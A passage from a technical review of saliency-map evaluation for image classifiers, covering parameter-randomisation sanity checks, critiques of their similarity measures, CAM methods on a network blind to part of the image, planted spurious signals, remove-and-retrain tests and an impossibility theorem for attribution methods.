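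Training changes which parts of the image Guided Backpropagation copies, but it doesn't make the map specific to a class. The first layer of a trained network contains many edge detectors, so patches without edges activate few filters and fade from the map. When Nie's team loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and left the later layers random, the Guided Backpropagation map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby". This changed the gradient map considerably but hardly affected the Guided Backpropagation map.

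### How relevance methods lose the last layers

Sixt and colleagues found that several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation fail the test as well, for a different reason. Under one common rule, known as the $z^+$-rule, each neuron $j$ passes its relevance only to inputs that contributed positively to it. Input $i$, with activation $h_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$, receives the share

$$Z_{ij} = \frac{[w_{ij} h_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{kj} h_k]^+},$$

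where $[\cdot]^+$ sets negative numbers to zero. The map is the product of one such matrix per layer, applied to the relevance of the chosen logit. None of the matrices has negative entries, and Sixt's team proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix sends every input in the same direction. The relevance that arrives from the last layers can then change only the strength and sign of the map, not its pattern.

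Two neurons per layer are enough to show this. Suppose each layer redistributes relevance by the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and that the map for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the map for "dog" as (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Each further layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, so after five layers the maps are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). The gradient avoids this because its matrices also have negative entries, which can drive two signals apart again.

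Sixt's team confirmed the effect on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For one group of methods, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the team randomised some of the convolutional layers. The group included Deep Taylor Decomposition, Guided Backpropagation, the common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation that treat positive and negative contributions separately, and PatternAttribution, which had given stable maps under both input shifts that Kindermans and colleagues tried. These methods also produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random one, and for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in a picture with a cat and a dog.

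DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that passed. It also handles positive and negative contributions separately, but lets each affect the other during the backward pass. When Sixt's team removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. The simplest version of layer-wise relevance propagation, $\mathrm{LRP}_z$, also avoids the problem, because it is equivalent to gradient × input in networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling. Whether LRP passes therefore depends on which rule is used.

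Sixt's team suggest that nobody noticed this earlier because the usual datasets have only one object class per image. A map that ignores the class still highlights the right object in such an image.

### One cause or two?

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes a single explanation for both kinds of failure. Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$-rule each discard negative terms during the backward pass, and the paper shows that this makes the map more like the input. This happens even with random weights, provided they are equally likely to point in any direction. Weights drawn from a ring-shaped distribution, which meets this condition, gave maps that resembled the photograph about as closely as those from normally distributed weights. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour the diagonals,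 gave maps that resembled it much less.

Zheng and colleagues also compared randomising VGG-16's upper layers with removing most of their weights, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layers. The maps lost much of their content when the weights were removed, but stayed nearly intact when they were randomised. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they take to predict that no change to the top layers can affect the maps. But the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes matrices with empty or orthogonal columns, and removing nearly all the weights may well produce such matrices. The experiment does show that the result of a sanity check depends on whether one randomises the weights or removes them.

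### Later results

Recent tests mostly confirm the failures of the relevance methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, which splits a network into two parts that only increase with their inputs, then propagates relevance through them. When the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, SplitLRP maps had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 with the originals and a HOG score of about 0.99. The plain gradient scored between 0.19 and 0.42 on all the measures. Parts that only increase have no negative weights, so the rank-one theorem would predict roughly the result seen for SplitLRP.

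*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the cascade on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On the two CNNs, the gradient and Grad-CAM came closest to zero similarity. $\mathrm{LRP}_\varepsilon$, a close relative of gradient × input, kept a Spearman correlation of 0.34 and a HOG score of 0.46 on fully randomised VGG-16. Multiplying by the image may account for part of this remaining similarity.

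LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, kept HOG scores of about 0.86 in the same tests, although they use only the network's outputs. This is probably because both divide the picture into segments and give every pixel in a segment the same value. HOG measures outlines, and the outlines of the segments depend only on the picture, so the values inside them could change completely without lowering the HOG score much.

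*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the backward calculations that produce the maps, treating each map as the sum of many weighted paths through the network. The distribution of paths changed sharply as soon as the top layer was randomised, even for methods whose maps stayed similar. The calculations therefore depend on the learned weights, but adding the paths into one score per pixel removes much of that dependence.

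In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, SmoothGrad did less well than one might expect from the gradient's results. The study reports Spearman correlations with the original maps for 40 pictures of apple leaves.

| Layers randomised, from the top down | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
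| and blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, independently of what the classifier learned. The drop from 0.81 to 0.32 complicates this conclusion, because it means the map depends on the trained middle layers. The map depends little on how the top layers turn the middle layers' features into a diagnosis. Grad-CAM's 0.39 is not surprising, since randomising the classifier leaves the feature maps unchanged.

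IG and gradient × input did well in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which tests a weather forecasting model with five sets of random weights. This does not necessarily conflict with the results on photographs, because *GNN-VIEW* compares maps by Pearson correlation, which takes signs into account, and IG's signed correlation also fell to about zero in 2018.

The test results depend on how the network was trained as well as on the method. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, computed five kinds of map for 11 networks, some trained from scratch and others pretrained on large image collections. The pretrained networks' maps depended more on the learned weights. A method can therefore look worse in these tests only because the network it explains has learned less.

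## Do the sanity checks measure what they claim to?

The parameter randomisation test can show that a saliency map doesn't depend on what a network has learned, but not which of two methods explains the network better. How much a map seems to change also depends on the signs of its scores, the contents of the picture, the order in which researchers randomise the layers, and how noisy the map was at the start. Most critics accept Adebayo and colleagues' premise that a map should depend on the model, but dispute how to measure that dependence and what to conclude from it.

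### Signs, blank pixels and the input multiplier

The dispute predates the best-known version of the tests. In an early workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights gave explanations much like those of trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that, for integrated gradients (IG), this result came from discarding the signs of the scores and including black pixels, which IG with a black baseline always scores as zero.

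Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascade on 50 digits. When they ignored the signs of the saliency values, the Spearman correlation over all pixels stayed close to 1. Over the non-black pixels alone, it dropped sharply when they randomised the output layer and then levelled off at about 0.4. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. They also multiplied each image by two random vectors, a test that Adebayo and colleagues had used too. The two products had an average correlation of 0.424, so the image alone explains the 0.4.

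They also drew the maps with separate colours for positive and negative scores. As more layers were randomized, parts of a digit 8 switched from positive to negative, and the total of the scores approached zero. The total had to fall because completeness ties it to the logit of the original class, which had collapsed. Rescaling each map for display hides this drop.

Adebayo and colleagues responded in their later paper by reporting correlations both with and without signs. Their concern about viewers still applies, because many published heatmaps show only the size of each score. Sundararajan and Taly agree that careless displays lose information, and they limit their claim to IG on MNIST.

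In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the resemblance comes from multiplying by the image by computing IG with and without the factor $x - x'$. On an Inception network, the maps without the factor looked random from the third stage of the cascade, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of ordinary IG. The signed Spearman correlation fell to about zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was random. SSIM and Spearman correlation therefore lead to different conclusions about the ordinary IG maps.

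Kokhlikyan's team got a different result for text when they used BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of short sentences. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, so they added up the IG scores within each list. After randomisation, the typical similarity to the original scores was close to zero, with or without the multiplier. Word representations have no outline for the multiplier to copy, and positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum. However, the main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. IG also passed on images when similarity was measured with a signed correlation, so the choice of measure explains some of the difference.

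Kokhlikyan and colleagues suspect that randomisation also makes the network's function rougher, which adds noise to the gradients. As evidence, they cite infidelity, the squared error in using a map to predict how the output responds to a change in the image. For ordinary IG, it rose from 2.8 in the trained network to 12.7 million partway through the cascade. Replacing ReLU with softplus, and max pooling with a smooth version of the maximum, lowered infidelity considerably. But infidelity grows with the square of the output, so if a random network's logits are a thousand times larger, its infidelity is a million times larger even if the map is equally good. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the maps got worse.

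### Pictures with only one thing to highlight

A digit on a black background is the only thing in the picture that any network can respond to, trained or not. A map that highlights the digit might therefore be right for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, but it also determines which images the researchers test. To separate the two influences, they average over tasks:

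$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,\big[A(F_t, x) - A(F_{\text{random}}, x)\big].$$

Here $F_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability of that task given the image. The original test considers only the usual task for each dataset. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which the right map should look different from a random network's:

- For one task, they deleted half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones.
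- For another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and a second learned to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- For the third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two determined the label, and a fine-tuned ResNet18 reached an accuracy of about 77%.

In the two-object tasks, the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, but the random networks' maps did not. Guided Backpropagation also gave clearly different maps for an ordinary digit when the network had learned to look for missing halves. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the checks give no reason to prefer the gradient, and that a properly controlled check may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

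They judged the maps by eye. Their results don't contradict the earlier explanation of why Guided Backpropagation fails, because its maps depend on the lower layers, and training a network to find rectangles changes those layers. Their experiments also compare different networks, while Sixt and colleagues compared the maps for two classes in one network. The picture Sixt and colleagues used contained both a cat and a dog, so the maps could have highlighted different objects, and confounding can't explain why they were nearly the same.

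Averaging over tasks also makes the criterion easy to satisfy, because a clear difference on one task is enough. Someone who uses a classifier on one kind of image cares more about whether the maps depend on the weights for those images.

### What survives under a random top layer

The cascade starts at the output, so its early stages leave most of the network intact. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a correct map should then stay partly the same. They write the network as

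$$f(x) = g\big(\phi(x), \theta\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $\theta$ holds the random weights of the upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, $f$ can't respond to it either, whatever $\theta$ is. A correct map must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation, and these shared zeros make the maps more alike.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and each large one is at least $K$ times any small one. If the large ones make a positive total contribution, the chance that the small ones contribute more is at most

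$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_S/n_L}}{K}\right).$$

With $K = 10$ and equal numbers of each, this is about 3%. With a hundred small activations for every large one, it is 25%. Regions of the image that strongly activate the trained layers are therefore likely to dominate the map when the top layers are random.

The theorem covers only the size of contributions to a single neuron, not their signs. Suppose two features have activations of 10 and 1. With trained weights of 1 and −1, they contribute 10 and −1 to the logit. With random weights of −0.8 and 0.9, they contribute −8 and 0.9. The first feature dominates in both cases, so an unsigned map hardly changes, even though that feature now counts against the class instead of for it. Binder and colleagues agree that unsigned comparisons make the problem worse. Their argument explains why an unsigned map may keep its outline, but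 it doesn't explain why a signed map should keep its pattern.

They illustrate the argument with VGG-16, keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest five times. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave low scores to a lake surface and to grass, and high scores to the outline of a fish, before and after randomisation. The example is weakened by the version of the method they used in most of the convolutional layers, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, much like the rule that Sixt's team found to lose information from the last layers. The maps might have stayed similar for that reason too.

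Skip connections can preserve even more. When Binder's team randomised one convolution near the top of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated with their old values because much of the signal had bypassed the random weights, so a saliency map that stayed similar was correct. This is a good objection to randomising one layer at a time, but it matters less for cascading randomisation, where the output layer is also random and the logits are meaningless.

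Srinivas and Fleuret want a stricter test instead, in which a map must respond to any parameter change that alters the function. The input gradient fails it. For the network

$$f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_0 x + b_0) + b_1,$$

the gradient is $w_1 w_0$ whenever the ReLU is on. Randomising $b_1$ can change the predicted class but never the gradient, and small changes to $b_0$ don't affect it either. Their full gradient passes because it includes the biases as separate terms.

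The gradient is correct here even though it fails the strict test. Changing $b_1$ shifts the logit equally for every image, so no pixel becomes more or less influential. The FullGrad heatmap would fail in the same way because it leaves out the biases of fully connected layers. The strict test therefore shows that even a correct map of sensitivities doesn't fully describe a decision.

### Noise looks like sensitivity to the model

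Binder and colleagues' other main objection concerns SSIM. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. For two unrelated noise patterns, the covariance is zero on average, so SSIM is close to zero. Uninformative noise thus gets an almost perfect result.

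Correlations have the same weakness. Suppose a method always draws the outline of the object and adds fresh random noise to each map. If the noise has the same variance as the outline, two maps of the same image have a correlation of 0.5. If the noise has nine times the variance, the correlation is 0.1. The noisier version looks more sensitive to the model, although neither version uses the weights.

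The comparison with noise is only partly fair to the input gradient. The gradient's fluctuations are exact derivatives determined by the weights, so they change when the weights change, and the gradient rightly passes the sanity check. But the amount of change reflects how rough the network's function is, so it can't show that the gradient explains the network better than a smoother map does.

Binder's team noticed the problem when they compared the randomisation results with an occlusion test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the patches that each method scored highest with blurred copies and recorded the fall in the class score. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation beat the gradient, gradient × input and IG, which had ranked above them in the randomisation test. But the occlusion test may favour maps that trace edges, since blurring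 removes detail at an edge and hardly changes a flat area. The team acknowledges that occlusion results depend on how the image is altered.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two replacements for the model parameter randomisation test, or MPRT. Smooth MPRT removes noise from the maps before comparing them:

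1. Average the trained network's maps of 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does.
2. Randomise the network from the bottom layer up, and average the copies' maps again after each stage.
3. Compare each new average with the original one.

Starting the randomization at the bottom layer destroys the trained features first, so strong activations can't carry over from intact lower layers. But because the maps are averaged, the test no longer evaluates the user's original maps.

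Hedström and colleagues found that averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods considerably but hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. This confirms that noise had helped the gradient methods. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so about nine tenths of it remained. Either noise explains only a small part of the difference, or the averaging left much of the noise in place.

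Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of one map into $B$ bins and computes the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The entropy is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The test then randomises the whole network, computes the new map's entropy $\hat\xi$, and reports the relative rise, $(\hat\xi - \xi)/\xi$. For example, if 80% of the pixels are in one bin and 20% in another, the entropy is 0.50. If randomisation spreads them evenly over four bins, it becomes 1.39, and the result is 1.77. Hedström's team expect a good method to give a positive result, because a random network should yield a less informative map.

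This test needs only two maps per image and keeps the signs, but it doesn't measure where the scores are. If a four-pixel map changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), the entropy stays the same and the result is 0, although the highlighted pixel has moved. The entropy of a map that already looks like noise also can't rise much. This may be why Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad here, the opposite of its position in 2018. Random maps usually ranked low, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked slightly below them.

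To compare the tests, Hedström and colleagues checked whether each one gave stable results after minor changes to the images or weights and different results after disruptive ones. A perfect test would score 1. Over 16 combinations of dataset, network and methods, Efficient MPRT averaged 0.65, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and the original MPRT 0.61. The original was never the best, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The revisions improve modestly on the original and rank methods differently.

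### How researchers use the checks in 2026

Recent studies vary in how far they address these criticisms. *FedXCrop*, the crop disease study in which SmoothGrad's maps changed much less than Grad-CAM's after the classifier was randomised, uses the original design, so several of the objections apply to it. Each photograph shows one leaf against a plain background, the trained features were still in place, and the SmoothGrad maps used absolute gradients, which hide any reversal of sign. The study also doesn't compare two random networks, which would show how much similarity to expect from the leaf and the architecture alone.

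Still, *FedXCrop* makes sensible use of the randomisation result. SmoothGrad's brightest pixel fell on diseased tissue in 62% of the relevant images, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. But diseased spots contrast strongly with the rest of the leaf, so a method that follows image structure would find them whether or not the classifier used them. The randomisation result is a good reason not to take SmoothGrad's success as evidence about the classifier.

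*GNN-VIEW*, the weather forecasting study, has better controls. It randomises all the weights at once and compares the random networks' maps with each other as well as with the trained network's. For forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the trained network's IG maps were less similar to the random networks' maps than those maps were to each other. Training had therefore changed the maps from what the architecture and the input produce by themselves. The study uses Pearson correlation because the maps contain many scores near zero, which would inflate Spearman correlation much as black pixels do in MNIST.

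IG's ranking of the input variables partly followed the size of the inputs, which may have been due to the multiplier. *GNN-VIEW* therefore adds a deletion test that sets each of 166 input fields to its average and records the change in the forecast. IG's scores predicted these changes better than the size of the inputs did. The network is not a CNN and the inputs are not photographs, so this result doesn't show that IG is reliable for image classifiers, but the same controls would work there.

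### What a failure and a pass establish

A failed check is most informative when the whole network is randomized, the comparison keeps the signs of the map's values, and the trained network's map is as similar to the random networks' maps as those maps are to each other. In that case, the map shows nothing that the network learned about that image. If a map changes only when the lower layers are randomized, it may still reflect learned features. But it can't explain why the network chose one class over another, because that choice depends on the upper layers, which don't affect the map. Without a control, a moderate similarity such as 0.4 could come from the image, the architecture or the layers left intact.

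Passing the sanity check is very weak evidence that a method's scores are correct. If a method passes by Spearman correlation, rearranging the pixels of all its maps in the same fixed way doesn't change the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps. The scrambled method therefore passes too, although it highlights the wrong pixels. Reversing the sign of every score doesn't change the correlation either.

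Researchers can also adapt a failing method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation by comparing the gradients of all the logits and setting some pixels to zero. The paper claims only that these changes may improve the maps, and it calls for checks that disrupt the network less.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tried, including Guided Backpropagation, passes by that standard. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs are a more demanding test because only one of the two pictures determines the label, so a map that highlights the other is probably wrong.

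## Do saliency maps show what a network is known to rely on?

Saliency maps often highlight a clue that a network uses, but they can also highlight parts of the image that it ignores. Researchers can check this when they build the network or the training images themselves, because they know in advance which parts of an image matter. In such tests, maps usually pick out a visible, local clue if the image contains it. They do much worse when the clue is a blurred background, and they have given little help to people who didn't already suspect the clue.

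### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (IJCAI 2025), tested Grad-CAM and seven related methods on a classifier whose output cannot depend on the bottom of the image. They removed the last pooling layer of VGG16, so that its last feature maps have 14 rows, and trained it on ImageNet with the next layer's weights for the bottom nine rows fixed at zero. Convolutions mix neighbouring rows, so part of the image area corresponding to those nine rows can still affect the output, but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows cannot. A correct map should leave this strip, which is 24% of the image, blank. The network is still a realistic classifier, with a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

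They then made two sets of 100 animal pictures with something to highlight in both parts. For the first set, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another of the same class. For the second, they used an image generator to draw one animal on top of another, then cropped each picture so that one animal was mostly in the unseen strip. The table shows the map's size within the strip as a percentage of its total size, where size is the square root of the sum of squared scores.

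| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

These percentages look worse than they are, because a completely uniform map would score 49%, and a score of 22.7% means that the strip holds about 5% of the sum of squared scores. Grad-CAM therefore mostly highlights the part of the picture that the network can use, while Eigen-CAM does no better than a uniform map.

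The error arises because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for all positions. Suppose a feature map has two cells, with activations of 1 at the top and 3 at the bottom, and the class score is twice the top cell's activation. The gradient is 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom, so the average weight is 1 and the saliency map is (1, 3). The bottom cell is three times as bright as the top one, even though it can't affect the score. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives (2, 0).

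HiResCAM makes the opposite error in the experiment. It leaves the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% has no influence on the output. The pixels in between can affect the output through cells higher up in the 14 × 14 map, and enlarging the map to the size of the image doesn't account for this.

For the theory, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, the full version of the study, analyse a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, max pooling, and a linear layer whose weights for the lower half are zero. All the other weights are random, with standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i, j)$ satisfies

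$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ge \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert,$$

where $m$ is the patch of the image at that position, and the feature maps measure $h \times w$ before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the half that the network ignores. Much of this comes from Grad-CAM's final ReLU. The random weights are as often negative as positive, so the expected score before the ReLU is zero, and discarding the negative scores makes the average positive. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, for which the restricted VGG16 is the better evidence.

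The fault also occurs only in networks with a layer that treats positions differently, such as VGG16. ResNets average each feature map before a single linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every position in a map, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical results. The input gradient, gradient × input and IG would pass this test on any network, because the derivative with respect to a pixel that can't affect the output is always zero.

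### Planted backgrounds, tags and blur

Researchers can also plant a misleading clue in the training images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small CNN to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them.

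One test compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with a mask that assigns all the attribution to the background. On SSIM, the similarity measure from the sanity checks, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, which use the square or the variance of noisy gradients, scored below 0.08. A second test used a mask in which the background was weighted by each method's own map of the same background without the animal, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

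The second set of scores shows that adding an animal hardly changed each method's map of the background. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that traced the bamboo's edges regardless of what the network had learned would also score well. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82 even though it fails the randomisation tests.

Maps were less useful for finding mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the birds and dogs the wrong label, then compared each image's map with its map from a network that had learned from the correct label. The two maps had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 for every method. However, similar maps may have been correct here. The network trained with the wrong labels had a training accuracy of 93.2%. If this figure counts the wrong labels as correct, the network may have failed to learn up to two thirds of them, and would then probably have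 processed those images much as the other network did.

Two years later, some of the same researchers added a comparison that the background test lacked, with networks that don't use the planted signal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used hand X-rays (for estimating bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one class. They then added the same signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the signal if it moved more than 85% of these images to the class with the planted signal, and required a figure below 10% for the normal networks.

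The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled a mask that highlights only the tag.

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, network relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, network ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, network relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, network ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

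On the hand X-rays, all four methods scored higher when the network used the tag. On the dog photographs, the differences were small, and the gradient's map resembled the mask more when the network did not use the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can falsely suggest that a network relies on a tag. SSIM may exaggerate the problem. The mask is blank except for the tag, so any mostly blank map will resemble it over most of the image. With the blurred background, all the methods did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

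A user who doesn't know about the tag may only inspect images without one. For such images of hands, the maps of the faulty and normal networks had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG, and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps differed. But no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and retraining a normal network from a new random start also changes its maps considerably, so the user couldn't tell that the difference came from a fault.

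*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds with a way to compare all types of explanation when the signal is unknown. Its more optimistic subtitle states that some explanations may be effective in this case.

### Removing pixels and retraining

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels a network uses. Deleting pixels to find out can mislead, because the network may react to the holes themselves. The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) avoids this by deleting the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest from every training and test image, then training a new network on the result. If the new network is much less accurate, the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining pixels didn't provide. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reports that in the original ROAR experiments, several methods, including the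 input gradient, did no better than random rankings.

Shah and colleagues changed the test to compare the top and the bottom of the ranking directly. They made one dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of each image's pixels and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%, trained a new network on each, and subtracted the accuracies:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

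A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful than the highest-ranked ones. Shah and colleagues applied the test to gradient maps on four image datasets. For a fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers, the score was positive whenever they left out any pixels. Across the datasets, however, they found that ordinary networks can badly violate the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more, while adversarially trained networks consistently satisfied it.

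Any such test is limited because it never measures how the original network behaves without those pixels. If two pixels are equal in every image and a network uses only the first, its gradient map, (1, 0), is correct. But a new network can learn the task perfectly from either pixel alone, so both accuracies are perfect and DiffROAR is zero, the same as for a random map. The test measures which pixels contain useful information, and the original network may not use all of them.

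The deletions can also carry information. If a map traces a digit and we replace the traced pixels with a uniform colour, the new network may be able to identify the digit from the shape of the deleted area. A correct map could then seem to have missed the important pixels.

### A clue that could have been somewhere else

Retraining can't show which features a network uses, so Shah and colleagues also created a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which is unrelated to the class. The gradient maps of an ordinary ResNet18 and an ordinary fully connected network highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

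Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient also marks where the digit appears in other images. They proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the dataset, for networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width.

Even a linear model's gradient can highlight a block that contributed nothing to the score. Suppose each image has two blocks, each represented by a single number. The block with the digit is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the block without it is 0. The model $f = x_1 + x_2$ then classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is always (1, 1). For the image (1, 0), half of the gradient falls on the block without the digit. The gradient correctly describes the model's sensitivity, since putting a digit in the second block would change the output, but it doesn't identify which block determined the score for this image. Gradient × input gives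 (1, 0), which identifies the correct block, but only because the uninformative block happens to be 0.

*Explainable AI needs formalization*, a 2026 paper, raises a related problem about suppressor variables, which help a model despite having no statistical association with the answer. Suppose the first pixel contains a sign of disease plus the lamp's brightness, and the second contains only the lamp's brightness. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the lamp's brightness. The second pixel can't predict disease by itself, but the gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation, IG, LIME and SHAP can all give it a nonzero score. The paper treats this as a failure of these methods.

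I would call highlighting the second pixel a failure only for some uses. Changing that pixel alone changes the output, so the model relies on it, and a map of what the model uses should include it. But a doctor who took the highlighted pixel for a sign of disease would be wrong.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Tests with planted clues cover only the networks and clues researchers have tried. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, discussed earlier with IG's reversed rankings, applies to every complete and linear attribution method, including IG and SHAP.

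Suppose a user wants to know how a model responds when one pixel varies by up to $\delta$ from its current value. The user has two possible descriptions, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls", and has to choose between them using only the attributions. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the description. The theorem states that

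$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½, so it already reaches this limit.

One pixel is enough for an example. Let its value be 0.5, let the baseline be 0, and compare

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 1.5x - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.4).$$

Both functions output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the current value, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the pixel a score of 0.5 in both cases. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises $f$ and lowers $g$, so a positive score doesn't show which way the output will move. The gradient does show the direction, since it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$.

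The theorem makes two assumptions besides completeness and linearity:

- The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. In the example, the user asks about values close to 0.5 and the baseline is 0. A black pixel measured against a black baseline would not meet this condition.
- The class of possible models must be flexible enough to contain functions that behave as described near the image and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition, while linear models do not.

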